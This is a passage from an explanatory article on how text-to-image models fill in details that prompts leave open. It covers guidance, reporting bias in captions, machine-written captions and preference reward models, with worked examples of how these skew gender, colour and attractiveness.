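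Sammani and colleagues found that colour was among the first details to stop responding to a new prompt, while DAO's accuracy on colour was among those that improved most after step 6. Both results can be true if the colour is fixed before DAO can read it. "Early" may also mean different things in the two studies, since most of DAO's improvement on colour had occurred by step 13, which is still in the first half of the process.

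The opposite mistake is also possible. A detail that is readable at step 6 may still change if the prompt changes at step 7.

### Steering a picture through DAO

DAO might have answered correctly by picking up patterns that have no effect on the image. To check this, the researchers used DAO to change images. They chose a question with a desired and an undesired answer, such as "What medium is the image made in?" with "Pencil" and "Photography". They then trained a small add-on to the image model so that DAO favoured the desired answer at step 6.

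They did this for four artistic styles, sepia tones, plain compositions, golden-hour light and rain. Under a strict limit on how much the pictures could change overall, the add-on produced the desired attribute in 41% of them. Concept Sliders, an existing method, produced it in 17%, and the same training with the vision model in place of DAO produced it in 16%. With a looser limit, the add-on reached 81%, Concept Sliders 76% and the vision-model version 31%. DAO did worse than both alternatives only for plain compositions under the strict limit.

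So DAO's answers depend at least partly on features that shape the image. The add-on acts at all 28 steps, so the result doesn't show that the style or the weather is settled by step 6. The evaluation also used only 32 prompts per attribute, and none of the eight attributes was a person's sex, age or clothing.

### How a person's sex takes shape

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, had already studied such attributes with a simpler tool. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person" with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used a classifier to label each finished image as showing a man or a woman. For every layer and step, they fitted a logistic regression to predict that label from the activations. The two outcomes were largely linearly separable, meaning that a single flat boundary in activation space put most of the images that would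 show a man on one side and most of those that would show a woman on the other. The predictions were weak in the first 15 steps and improved after that.

Accuracy was highest after self-attention layers, which exchange information between parts of the picture, and lower after cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the prompt. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention makes separate random cues agree, so that if one area of the noise favours a certain hairstyle and another favours lipstick, the result is one consistent person.

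Experiments that changed the model's activations supported this account. Before any change, the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were about as uneven as a 90–10 split between the sexes. The researchers then pushed half the batches towards one sex and half towards the other. Changing activations after self-attention layers reduced the imbalance to about 56–44, while changing them after cross-attention layers in the same blocks reduced it only to about 76–24.

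Zaleska and colleagues argue that the sex of the person shown must come from the starting noise, since the prompt doesn't specify it. This is convincing for "a person" but less so for "a doctor", because the word "doctor" can itself make a man more likely. The noise then determines which pictures show a woman instead.

They also found that the model's activations differ depending on whether the prompt specified the person's gender or the model filled it in. A classifier could tell the two cases apart 62% of the time for men and 71% for women, where guessing would give 50%. Experiments that add a detail through the prompt may therefore miss part of how the model fills it in when the prompt leaves it out.

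### How guidance sharpens a skew

Guidance changes the distribution of pictures from which the starting noise selects one. In its usual form, classifier-free guidance, the program runs the network with the prompt and again with an empty prompt at each step, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

Each prediction can be converted into a score, the direction in which a small change to the picture raises its probability fastest. In mathematical terms, this is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) gives the combination as

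guided score = w · ∇ log p(x | c) + (1 − w) · ∇ log p(x)

where x is the picture, c is the prompt and w is the strength of guidance. At w = 1 the second term disappears and there is no guidance. A multiplier in front of a logarithm becomes a power inside it, and a sum of logarithms becomes a product, so the guided score is the gradient of log [p(x | c)^w · p(x)^(1 − w)]. The distribution that guidance aims for is therefore

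target ∝ p(x | c)^w · p(x)^(1 − w)

Suppose that 70% of the pictures for "a doctor" show men, that an empty prompt gives men and women equally often, and that w = 3. Then the weights are

men: 0.7³ × 0.5⁻² = 0.343 × 4 = 1.372

women: 0.3³ × 0.5⁻² = 0.027 × 4 = 0.108

and the share of men is 1.372 / (1.372 + 0.108), or about 93%. At w = 4.5, the strength in Yamamoto and colleagues' study, it would be about 98%.

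By Bayes' rule, the target is also proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^w, so it gives more weight to pictures that strongly suggest the prompt. In the example, a picture of a man is stronger evidence for the word "doctor" than a picture of a woman, and guidance amplifies that difference. If the empty prompt also gave 70% men, the two pictures would be equally strong evidence, and guidance would leave the share of men at 70%.

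The calculation is simplified in that it treats all pictures of men as interchangeable, and likewise all pictures of women. But the prompt also makes white coats and hospital wards more likely, and the result depends on how these combine with the person's sex.

Samplers also only approximate the distribution that guidance aims for. They apply the guidance formula to noisy pictures at every step, and sharpening noisy distributions differs from adding noise to a sharpened one. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved that guidance does not sample from the intended distribution. In the cases they analysed, stronger guidance pushed samples towards the edge of the range of pictures that fit the prompt. If the network's predictions contained any error, strong enough guidance pushed samples outside that range, which would explain why extreme settings distort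 images.

In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out what guidance actually produces in a simplified model with several clusters of pictures. Guidance exaggerated the features that distinguish each cluster. It also concentrated the samples, up to a limit, around the picture the model produces when every starting value is zero. In their simplest example, two equally common, symmetrically placed clusters remained equally common under strong guidance. Tests on large image models showed both effects, with a limited loss of variety.

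### Guidance in experiments

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how guidance changes the share of women in pictures of 33 occupations. With a version of FLUX.2, the share varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across guidance strengths from 1 to 5. At the most skewed strength, pictures of the average occupation showed the same sex about 94% of the time.

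Stronger guidance increased male majorities more often than female ones. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations covered by US labour statistics, using four wordings of each prompt. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the real-world majority gender's share in 96% of cases for mostly male occupations, but in only 40% for mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%.

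The formula may explain this, because guidance should leave the share of women unchanged when the prompt and the empty prompt give the same share. In the experiments this balance point was about 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2, which suggests the empty prompt leans towards women in both models. If an empty prompt gives 60% women, an occupation that is evenly split without guidance would fall to about 31% women at w = 3. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the balance points moved to 52% and 50%, and the difference between the sexes narrowed.

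A correction made at one guidance strength may not hold at another. In one version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its developers had tuned for balance, the share of women still varied by 19.3 percentage points across strengths. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that testing every setting takes a lot of computation because each combination of prompt, strength and seed requires a full run.

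Guidance also reduces variety in general. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the technique, reported that stronger guidance made individual samples more faithful but reduced the variety across samples. The best scores on FID, which reflects both realism and variety, came with little guidance. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), two measures of variety fell as the guidance of Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Choosing the starting noise more carefully recovered some of the loss at every guidance strength.

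Strong guidance reduces different kinds of variety at different stages of generation. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicted that it would reduce differences in the overall picture if applied early, and in fine detail if applied late. In an example with a futuristic city, guidance that was strongest near the end produced almost identical flying cars across samples, while constant guidance left their shapes and positions more varied. The paper recommends guidance that is weak at the start and end of generation and strong in the middle.

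### Models that draw token by token

An autoregressive generator makes a separate random draw for each token, or small piece of the image, so random choices add details until the end. Some multimodal models, such as the one *Transfusion* (2024) describes, make images by diffusion instead.

Early tokens have the widest influence because all the later ones depend on them. *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) added noise to tokens at different positions. Disturbing roughly the first 58 changed the structure of the whole image, while disturbing a similar number from position 250 onwards changed only local details. *Make It Efficient* (2025) found that the first tokens largely set the style and colour tone of the whole image, and that later ones mostly affect local texture.

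*LOCUS* (2026) found that the number and position of objects depended most on a short stretch of early tokens, while colour, size and material depended on tokens in the middle of the sequence, where the object appears. This is compatible with the overall colour tone being settled early, since a picture can be warm before the colour of a particular coat is decided. The order broadly resembles that of diffusion, but part of it has a different cause. These tokens follow the layout of the picture, so a detail may come late simply because it is near the bottom.

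*LOCUS* was designed to repair attributes that the user requested but the model got wrong. Details that the prompt leaves out may follow the same order, but its results don't establish this.

Even less is known about systems that reason in text before generating an image. If the reasoning describes the doctor as a woman in her fifties, her sex and approximate age are settled before the image model makes its first random draw, but both remain open if it mentions only the hospital. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often the reasoning specifies such details or how closely the finished image follows it.

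## How do gaps in training data become default details?

The starting noise selects one picture from the distribution a model has learned, and guidance changes the odds. Yellow bananas dominate that distribution mostly because of the pictures and captions the model learned from, including what the captions leave out.

### What people leave out of captions

Writers omit what readers take for granted, so their descriptions don't match the world. Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with photographs of a yellow Vespa scooter and some yellow bananas. The scooter's description included its colour, but the bananas' didn't, because bananas are typically yellow. The paper also compares captions with lists of the objects visible in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Of 73 kinds of object,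 the one that captions omitted most often was mentioned for only about half of the pictures that showed it.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain such omissions with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which include giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Counting the cats in a picture to write "six cats" takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and the exact number rarely matters. People also generally don't mention what is absent, so they wouldn't caption a photograph of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots". The researchers searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web images with English captions that was used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions actually describe a spatial relation such as "left of", while 3.2% contain the word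 "black". Collecting more captions wouldn't help much, because the people who write them have the same habits.

Reporting bias can make the unusual look normal in text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that people mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when it comes in several. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) counted the colour words that appear next to common nouns in LAION's English captions. The most frequent colour word was green for "banana" and black for both "cherry" and "swan".

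### How silence comes to mean yellow

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of bananas, 900 yellow and 100 green. Caption writers state the colour of 5% of the yellow bananas and 60% of the green ones, so 45 captions mention yellow and 60 mention green. An image generator trains on the pictures as well as the captions, so it doesn't learn that bananas are usually green.

| Caption | Yellow | Green | Share yellow |
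|---|---|---|---|
| States the colour | 45 | 60 | 43% |
| Leaves it out | 855 | 40 | 96% |
| All captions | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Nine in ten bananas in the photographs are yellow, but "green banana" appears in captions more often than "yellow banana". When a caption leaves out the colour, the banana is yellow 96% of the time. A model that copies its data perfectly will therefore draw a yellow banana for 96% of prompts that just say "a banana", compared with 90% in the photographs as a whole.

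In general, let s be the share of pictures with the typical detail. Let u be the fraction of their captions that omit it, and v the fraction of the other captions that omit the unusual detail. Then

share with the typical detail when captions omit it = s·u / [s·u + (1 − s)·v]

The result is larger than s whenever u is larger than v, that is, whenever people omit the typical detail more often than the unusual one.

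A model trained on such captions can still learn to draw a green banana on request. Kamath and colleagues point out that colour words combine easily with nouns, since black is about the same colour in "a pair of black shoes" as in "a black horse". A model can learn green from other objects and apply it to a banana. This helps explain why, in the *DIMCIM* tests, models could often draw, when asked, variants they seldom drew by default.

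### Comparing generated pictures with LAION

*GRADE* tested whether the details that models supply match those in training pictures whose captions omit them. The researchers chose 50 pairs of concept and attribute, such as a cookie and its shape, for each of three early Stable Diffusion models. They sampled 500 LAION captions per concept and had GPT-4o keep only those that mentioned the object itself and neither stated nor implied the attribute. "Cookie Policy" failed because it isn't about an edible cookie, and "a classic chocolate chip cookie" because it implies a round one. Human judgments of 1,000 captions showed that 95.4% of those GPT-4o kept were suitable, and that it kept 85.8% of the suitable ones.

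The researchers used up to 150 of these captions per concept. They labelled the original pictures, then gave the image model the same captions as prompts and generated 20 new pictures per caption. They also compared the LAION pictures with those from *GRADE*'s main test, whose prompts did not come from LAION.

| Model | Prompts | Entropy, generated | Entropy, LAION | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
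| SD-1.1 | LAION captions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| SD-1.1 | New prompts | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| SD-1.4 | LAION captions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| SD-1.4 | New prompts | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| SD-2.1 | LAION captions | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| SD-2.1 | New prompts | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Entropy is the normalized score from *GRADE*'s main test, where 0 means no variety. The correlation measures how closely the shares of each answer agree. The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. A distance of 0.10 means 10% of the pictures would need a different answer for the two sets to match.

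Similar entropies alone would be weak evidence, because one set could have mostly round cookies and the other mostly square ones. The correlations show that the same answers tend to be common in both sets. The match is weaker on new prompts, but half of those put the object in an odd setting such as a volcano crater. On average, the nouns in these odd prompts appear 956 times in LAION, compared with 30,655 times for those in ordinary prompts.

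This is strong correlational evidence that the models reproduce patterns in their training data. It doesn't show that the missing words caused the defaults, because nobody changed the captions and retrained a model. The test also lacks a comparison with pictures whose captions state the attribute. If the bananas in those pictures were just as yellow, the defaults would come from the pictures, and reporting bias would add little.

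The LAION result also can't explain why later models such as FLUX.1-dev vary less. FLUX's developers haven't published its training data, so researchers can't run the same comparison on it. The developers may have trained it on a narrower collection of pictures, or later training may have reduced the variety of its output.

### Do models copy a skew or exaggerate it?

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) makes the comparison that *GRADE* lacks, but for people's apparent sex instead of objects' attributes. It starts from the puzzling finding, reported in several studies, that models were more biased than their training data, although training is supposed to make a model match its data.

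They examined 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, generating 500 pictures per occupation from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, they also took 500 LAION pictures whose captions named it. They used CLIP to classify the people as men or women, discarding uncertain cases. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

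A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive value means the generated pictures are further from an even split. On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points.

59.5% of the training captions stated the person's gender, but none of the prompts did. Caption writers also mentioned gender more often when it was unusual for the job. For example, they mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

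The figures for engineers show how this can create apparent amplification. Women appear in 40% of the training pictures whose captions mention gender, 10% of those whose captions don't, and 25% overall, which implies about equal numbers of both kinds of caption. A model that perfectly copied the pictures whose captions don't mention gender would draw women 10% of the time when asked for "an engineer". That is 40 points from an even split, while the training pictures as a whole are 25 points from one. The model would therefore seem to amplify the imbalance by 15 points, even though it only reproduced the imbalance in the pictures whose captions leave gender out.

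The same word can also refer to different people in captions and prompts. "President" in a caption may mean the head of a business association or a basketball club, but the prompt "the face of a president" usually produced an image of a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt. The table shows how the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 changed.

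| Training pictures used for comparison | Apparent amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |

A final test used the training captions themselves as prompts, which reduced amplification to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because many of the captions stated the person's gender, and the model followed them 98.4% of the time. For captions that left gender out, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small.

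So most of the apparent amplification came from comparing the wrong pictures, but some of it remains unexplained. In the strictest comparison with fixed prompts, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" an occupation and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" one. Small changes in wording can even change which gender is in the majority. "A portrait photo of an attorney" mostly produced men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly produced women.

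The paradox changes the explanation, but someone who types "an engineer" would still see women 10% of the time, although the training set shows them 25% of the time. Developers who collect more balanced pictures may not fix the problem either. Suppose a training set has 500 male and 500 female mechanics, and captions mention gender at the rates found in LAION. Captions that leave gender out would then cover 350 men and 160 women. A model that reproduced those proportions would draw women only 31% of the time for "a mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use, which could reduce this gap.

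### When the skew in the data is known

Researchers can avoid the problem of mismatched captions by training models on simple labels and choosing how the data is skewed. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) did this with handwritten digits, most of which had a background colour specific to the digit, and with a set of faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. After training, the researchers kept each model fixed and varied only how it generated pictures.

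The same model could be more or less skewed than its training data, depending on its settings. The usual combinations appeared less often than in the training data with weak guidance and few steps, and more often with stronger guidance. More steps also tended to increase the skew. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew "a portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. An automatic score of picture quality levelled off while the share of men was still rising.

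Roos and colleagues suggest that with few steps, numerical errors push some pictures towards rarer combinations. They argue that a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model has learned. If so, a test with few steps may underestimate how strongly a model favours its defaults. However, we can't tell from the lawyer result whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the imbalance in its training data, because the researchers didn't measure the share of male lawyers in LAION.

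Further training can change defaults too. *DefaultShift* (2026) compared ordinary models with accelerated versions that generate pictures in fewer steps. Individual pictures still looked plausible, but some colours became more common across repeated samples. On 32 occupation prompts, gender bias rose by 0.070 in the Turbo version and changed little in the LCM and Lightning versions. An LCM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a slight decrease, so acceleration doesn't always increase bias.

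### Places and periods missing from the data

A model can also lack varied examples because few people photographed a place or put the pictures online. Basu, Bahl and colleagues studied this in *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), using three large English-language datasets: Re-LAION, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions. They took captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find place names in the captions and match them to countries with the help of a geographical database. A classifier then removed pictures that didn't show the thing mentioned.

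The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures that the researchers could match to a country, compared with 3.8% for African countries and 1.8% for South American countries. A country's number of pictures correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). South America's share rose to 26.4% among pictures with Spanish captions in Re-LAION, so a developer who trains only on English captions leaves out many pictures that are already online.

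More pictures of a country did not always add variety. Country-specific pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.3 looked realistic but covered much less of the range found in real photographs. Naming the country in a prompt may therefore replace a default house from a rich country with one from a poorer country.

Reporting bias also limits this study, because it counts only captions that name a place. Someone in Ohio who posts a picture of a house may not mention the United States, while a traveller in Ghana may well mention Ghana. If so, pictures without a stated location would be even more American than the counted ones, and they matter most for the prompt "a house". The opposite is also possible, since estate agents usually give an address. Settling this would require a reliable way to locate the unlabelled pictures.

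No comparable count by historical period seems to exist, but the record has obvious gaps. There are no photographs from 1650, so a model has to learn what a street looked like then from paintings, engravings, film stills, re-enactments and modern illustrations. Painters and their patrons chose which people and places to record, and some painters dressed biblical figures in the clothes of their own time, so a model that copied their pictures perfectly would also copy the anachronisms.

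Most surviving photographs of the 1880s are monochrome, and a caption such as "Victorian street" may not mention this because any viewer can see it. The model could then learn grey as part of what "Victorian" means, just as it learns yellow as part of "banana". Colour photographs from the period hardly exist, so a model prompted for one has to take the colours and surfaces from later pictures, and later objects may come with them. This is a plausible source of errors in historical scenes, but the geographic figures don't test it.

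### Captions written by machines

Since 2023, many developers have replaced most web captions with longer ones written by a model. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, as Betker, Goh and colleagues describe in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*. They note that human captions often leave out things such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of objects, and common-sense details such as colour and size. Web text may not describe the picture at all. The text with one photograph of a bathtub advertised a plumbing shop.

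Betker and colleagues first trained a captioning model on ordinary pairs of pictures and text, but it too tended to leave out details. They then trained it further on a small set of long descriptions that covered the background, colours, style and any visible text. For the bathtub, the new caption described a white tub, a wooden wall, three hanging lights, a large window and a potted plant. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones.

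Long captions change what a model can learn from a missing word. If a machine captions the 1,000 bananas from the earlier example and states the colour 98% of the time, whether the banana is yellow or green, only 20 captions leave it out. Those captions describe 18 yellow bananas and two green ones. That is 90% yellow, the same as in the full set, so reporting bias no longer adds any skew. But the model now has only 20 examples of a banana with no stated colour, down from 895, so its output for the prompt "a banana" depends more on how it generalises from captions unlike the prompt.

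The model could still learn most of what it knows about unstated colour from a small share of human captions. If 50 of the 1,000 captions are human and follow the earlier pattern, about 45 of them leave out the colour, compared with only 19 of the 950 machine captions. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published how often its captioner mentions colour.

Machine-written captions also leave things out. Kamath and colleagues found that negation, counting and relations in space and time were still uncommon in the partly machine-written training data of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. An estimated 6% of the texts in that data really involved counting, compared with 1.7% in LAION. For the same COCO photographs, the instructions given to caption writers for two newer datasets produced two to three times as much counting and spatial language as COCO's own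 instructions. Developers can therefore partly control which details captions leave out through the instructions they give.

A captioner's habits may also be hard to notice. Betker and colleagues warn that habits in punctuation, length and opening words, such as always starting with "a" or "an", can become biases of the image model. The same could happen with content. If a captioner calls every person in a white coat a doctor, the image model will learn to associate doctors with white coats, even if some of the people were pharmacists.

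Some developers keep more than one kind of caption. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a dataset with several captions for each picture and a record of where each came from. The developers use a model called CLIP to score how well the original web text matches the picture. They keep text with a high score, rewrite text with a middling score, and replace text with a low score. This could preserve more short captions, but it favours the ones that CLIP scores highly as descriptions.

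### Why short prompts then work badly

People often type short prompts, which a model trained on paragraphs has rarely seen. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of caption length by retraining a model on the same pictures with different captions. The researchers used ImageNet-22K, a large collection of labelled photographs. They had a model write a detailed paragraph and one short sentence about each picture, then varied the share of long captions in training. They tested the results with GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects with the right colours, numbers and positions.

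| Long captions in training | Short prompts | Short prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts rewritten at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The model trained only on long captions did worst with short prompts but was among the best with rewritten ones. Repeating a prompt 12 times adds no information about the scene, yet it raised that model's score from 0.17 to 0.49. Much of the model's trouble with short prompts must therefore come from their unfamiliar length rather than their missing details.

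Zeng and colleagues trained their final model only on long captions and used a language model to expand short prompts before generation. Betker and colleagues had taken a similar approach with DALL-E 3, using GPT-4. The expanded prompt suits the image model better, but the language model now supplies many of the details the user left open.

This is the closest available experiment on how captions affect the details a prompt leaves out, but it measures only the details a prompt requests. A low score means that the model often failed to draw what the prompt named. It doesn't show whether the bananas were more or less uniformly yellow. In *GRADE*, models that missed the requested object more often also tended to produce more varied pictures, so a lower score could even accompany more variety.

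Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) measured variety in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, but they did not control the training captions. They tested 13 open models released between 2022 and 2025, including Qwen-Image and Lumina 2.0. Each model generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories, either from the category's name alone or from detailed captions of real photographs. They then trained classifiers on the generated pictures and tested them on real ones.

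When prompts contained only names, pictures from newer models were generally less useful as training material, even though those models followed prompts better. The researchers also measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated picture close to them in CLIP's features. Many newer models produced dense clusters of similar pictures that covered little of the real range. Detailed captions increased coverage considerably, especially for the models that had done worst with names alone. Guidance was low, at 2.0, so strong guidance can't explain the result.

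Training on long captions is one possible cause, but the models also differ in their training pictures, architecture and later tuning. Part of the improvement came from the prompts themselves. A category's name stays the same for all 500 pictures, while 500 captions of real photographs describe 500 different scenes, so the captions added variety from outside more than they restored the model's own.

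### Generated pictures as training data

Models can also pick up defaults from pictures that earlier models generated. *MONET* (2026) trained six models on mixtures of real ImageNet photographs and pictures from FLUX.2-klein-4B, with the generated share ranging from 0% to 100%. Adding generated pictures improved the match between text and image, but relying on them too heavily reduced the variety of the models' output. Including 25% real photographs in the mixture restored much of that variety.

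The study measured variety as the average visual difference between pictures, so it doesn't show which details became more uniform. It does show that the choice of training pictures can cause a loss of variety, whereas *GRADE*'s comparison with LAION could show only a correlation.

Developers already use such mixtures. In its main low-resolution training, Zeng and colleagues' i1 model drew equally on 11 datasets. Three of these consist of generated images, including a set from Midjourney, and together they supplied about 27% of the training pictures at that stage. The largest set of real photographs, YFCC100M, made up 58% of the original collection but only about 9% of the equally weighted mixture. The researchers chose equal weighting because it gave good scores for following prompts and rendering text. Those scores don't measure whether it also made the model's default kitchen look more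 like Midjourney's.

Zeng and colleagues cut their ImageNet training set from 13.7 million distinct pictures to 0.4 million, repeating each one more often, and the scores barely fell. A model needs to see only a few kinds of kitchen to draw one when asked, but it might need to see many more to avoid drawing the same one every time.

No one seems to have published a test of whether adding or removing a word such as "yellow" in the training captions, with the pictures unchanged, affects the colours of the bananas a model generates. Zeng and colleagues have released their model, code and data pipeline, which would make such a test possible.

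## How does human feedback favour some details over others?

The defaults a model learns from captioned pictures can change later, because many developers tune the model for higher scores from a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of 18 models with public weights that appeared on the LMArena leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through some form of preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation was unclear for the other five.

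### From choices to a score

Researchers often use three reward models: PickScore, ImageReward and Human Preference Score (HPS). Each takes a picture and a prompt and returns a single number. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes their training data. For PickScore, visitors to a website typed their own prompts and picked one of the resulting images. For ImageReward, annotators rated pictures on fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the prompt, and then ranked them. For the second version of HPS, a language model edited users' prompts to improve them and remove bias. Ten image models then generated the pictures, and annotators ranked them, giving more weight to quality than to how well the pictures matched the prompt.

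A reward model usually starts as a copy of CLIP or a similar network. In the standard method, the difference between two scores is a prediction about what people will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two pictures made from the same prompt. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for picture A predicts that 73% of people would choose it. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The network can then score millions of pictures that nobody has looked at.

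### A vote on the whole picture

Suppose a rater compares two pictures for the prompt "a doctor in a hospital". One shows a man with normal hands and the other a woman with six fingers on one hand. The rater chooses the man because of the hands, but the dataset records only which picture won. That choice fits a preference for male doctors just as well as a preference for five fingers. It also counts in favour of his age, his white coat and the colour of the wall.

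Irrelevant details should cancel out over many comparisons, since a picture of a doctor with six fingers will lose whether the doctor is a man or a woman. They don't cancel out if raters lean slightly towards one version of a detail, even without noticing, or if one version appears more often in the better pictures. For example, an image model may draw male doctors better because it was trained on more pictures of them.

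Mannering and colleagues tested for a bias of the first kind. They asked 47 people to rank 20 sets of four faces each and told them all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive each face was. The researchers looked only at the two real photographs in each set, which should differ little in fidelity. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetics). The effect was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetics (p = 0.028). One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

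The researchers also used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. They matched AI-generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 out of 100 against real faces with an average of 34.1. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead on the Elo scale, which corresponds to winning roughly two comparisons in three. In a second match, the real faces were more attractive, at 63.5 to 53.7, and finished about 12 points ahead. The two results aren't directly comparable because the difference in attractiveness was much smaller in the second match.

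Reward models trained on such choices show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues used software to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs of faces, producing 16,000 pictures. The attractiveness edit correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore, two versions of HPS and another preference model called MPS, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.68. The correlation for ImageReward was 0.30, and it disappeared when each picture had a detailed caption. CLIP, which several of these reward models are built on, showed no such pattern, so the pattern probably came from the preference data.

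Editing a face to look more attractive may also change other things, such as picture quality. But the third version of HPS still gave higher scores to more attractive faces in two sets of unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in both.

ImageReward's instructions may explain its weaker lean. Its annotators had to consider fidelity and the match with the prompt, while PickScore's volunteers read "Click the image you personally prefer." The two datasets differ in other ways, but the user study found that the wording of the instructions matters.

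### How a small lean grows

Developers use these scores at several stages. Before training, they can use them to filter the data. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) mentions that an aesthetic predictor helped remove low-quality pictures from Stable Diffusion's training data. The predictor, which the LAION project published, scores a picture without using its prompt. Mannering and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Taylor and colleagues, which found that the predictor systematically scored pictures of women higher than pictures of men. Filtering by that score would therefore remove more of the pictures of men than of women, whatever their captions.

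After training, a developer can generate several pictures for each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose half of a model's doctors are women, but pictures of men always score slightly higher. If the system picks the best of eight, the user sees a woman only when all eight pictures show women, which happens one time in 256. Real preferences are less consistent, but repeated selection strengthens them in the same way.

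Fine-tuning changes the image model itself. To keep it from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward and maximise

average reward − β · KL(tuned model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the tuned model's distribution of pictures differs from the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this is

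p_tuned(x | c) ∝ p_original(x | c) · e^(r(x, c)/β)

where x is a picture, c is the prompt and r is the reward.

Suppose the original model draws equal numbers of male and female doctors, and raters choose the picture of a man 55% of the time when the pictures are otherwise equally good. By the earlier formula, this preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a man by e², or about 7.4, so about 88% of the doctors are men. With β = 0.05, about 98% are. Tuning produces this imbalance even though nobody wanted it and most raters would hardly have noticed their own preference.

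When Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reward scores, the generated faces became more attractive over three rounds of training, as judged by an automatic predictor, and noticeably younger and more female.

The remaining method leaves the image model unchanged and searches for starting noise that leads to a higher-scoring picture. Mannering and colleagues did this for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". PixArt-α followed the prompt well at first, and its faces had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of optimisation with HPS, the average was 0.87. HPS is supposed to measure both how well a picture fits its prompt and how good it looks, yet the HPS score rose as the pictures moved away from the prompt.

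### When optimisation changes a person's race

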